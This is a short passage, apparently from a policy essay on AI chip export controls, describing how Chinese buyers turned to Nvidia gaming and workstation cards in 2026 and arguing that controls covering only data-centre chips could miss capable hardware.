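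Restrictions on the largest chips can also push buyers towards smaller ones. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026 to make up for a shortage of data-centre chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. These cards are a poor substitute for now because they are mostly useful for simpler work. If models needed less memory, the cards would become a much better substitute, and a policy that tracked only data-centre chips would miss a growing share of the machines that could run an advanced system.
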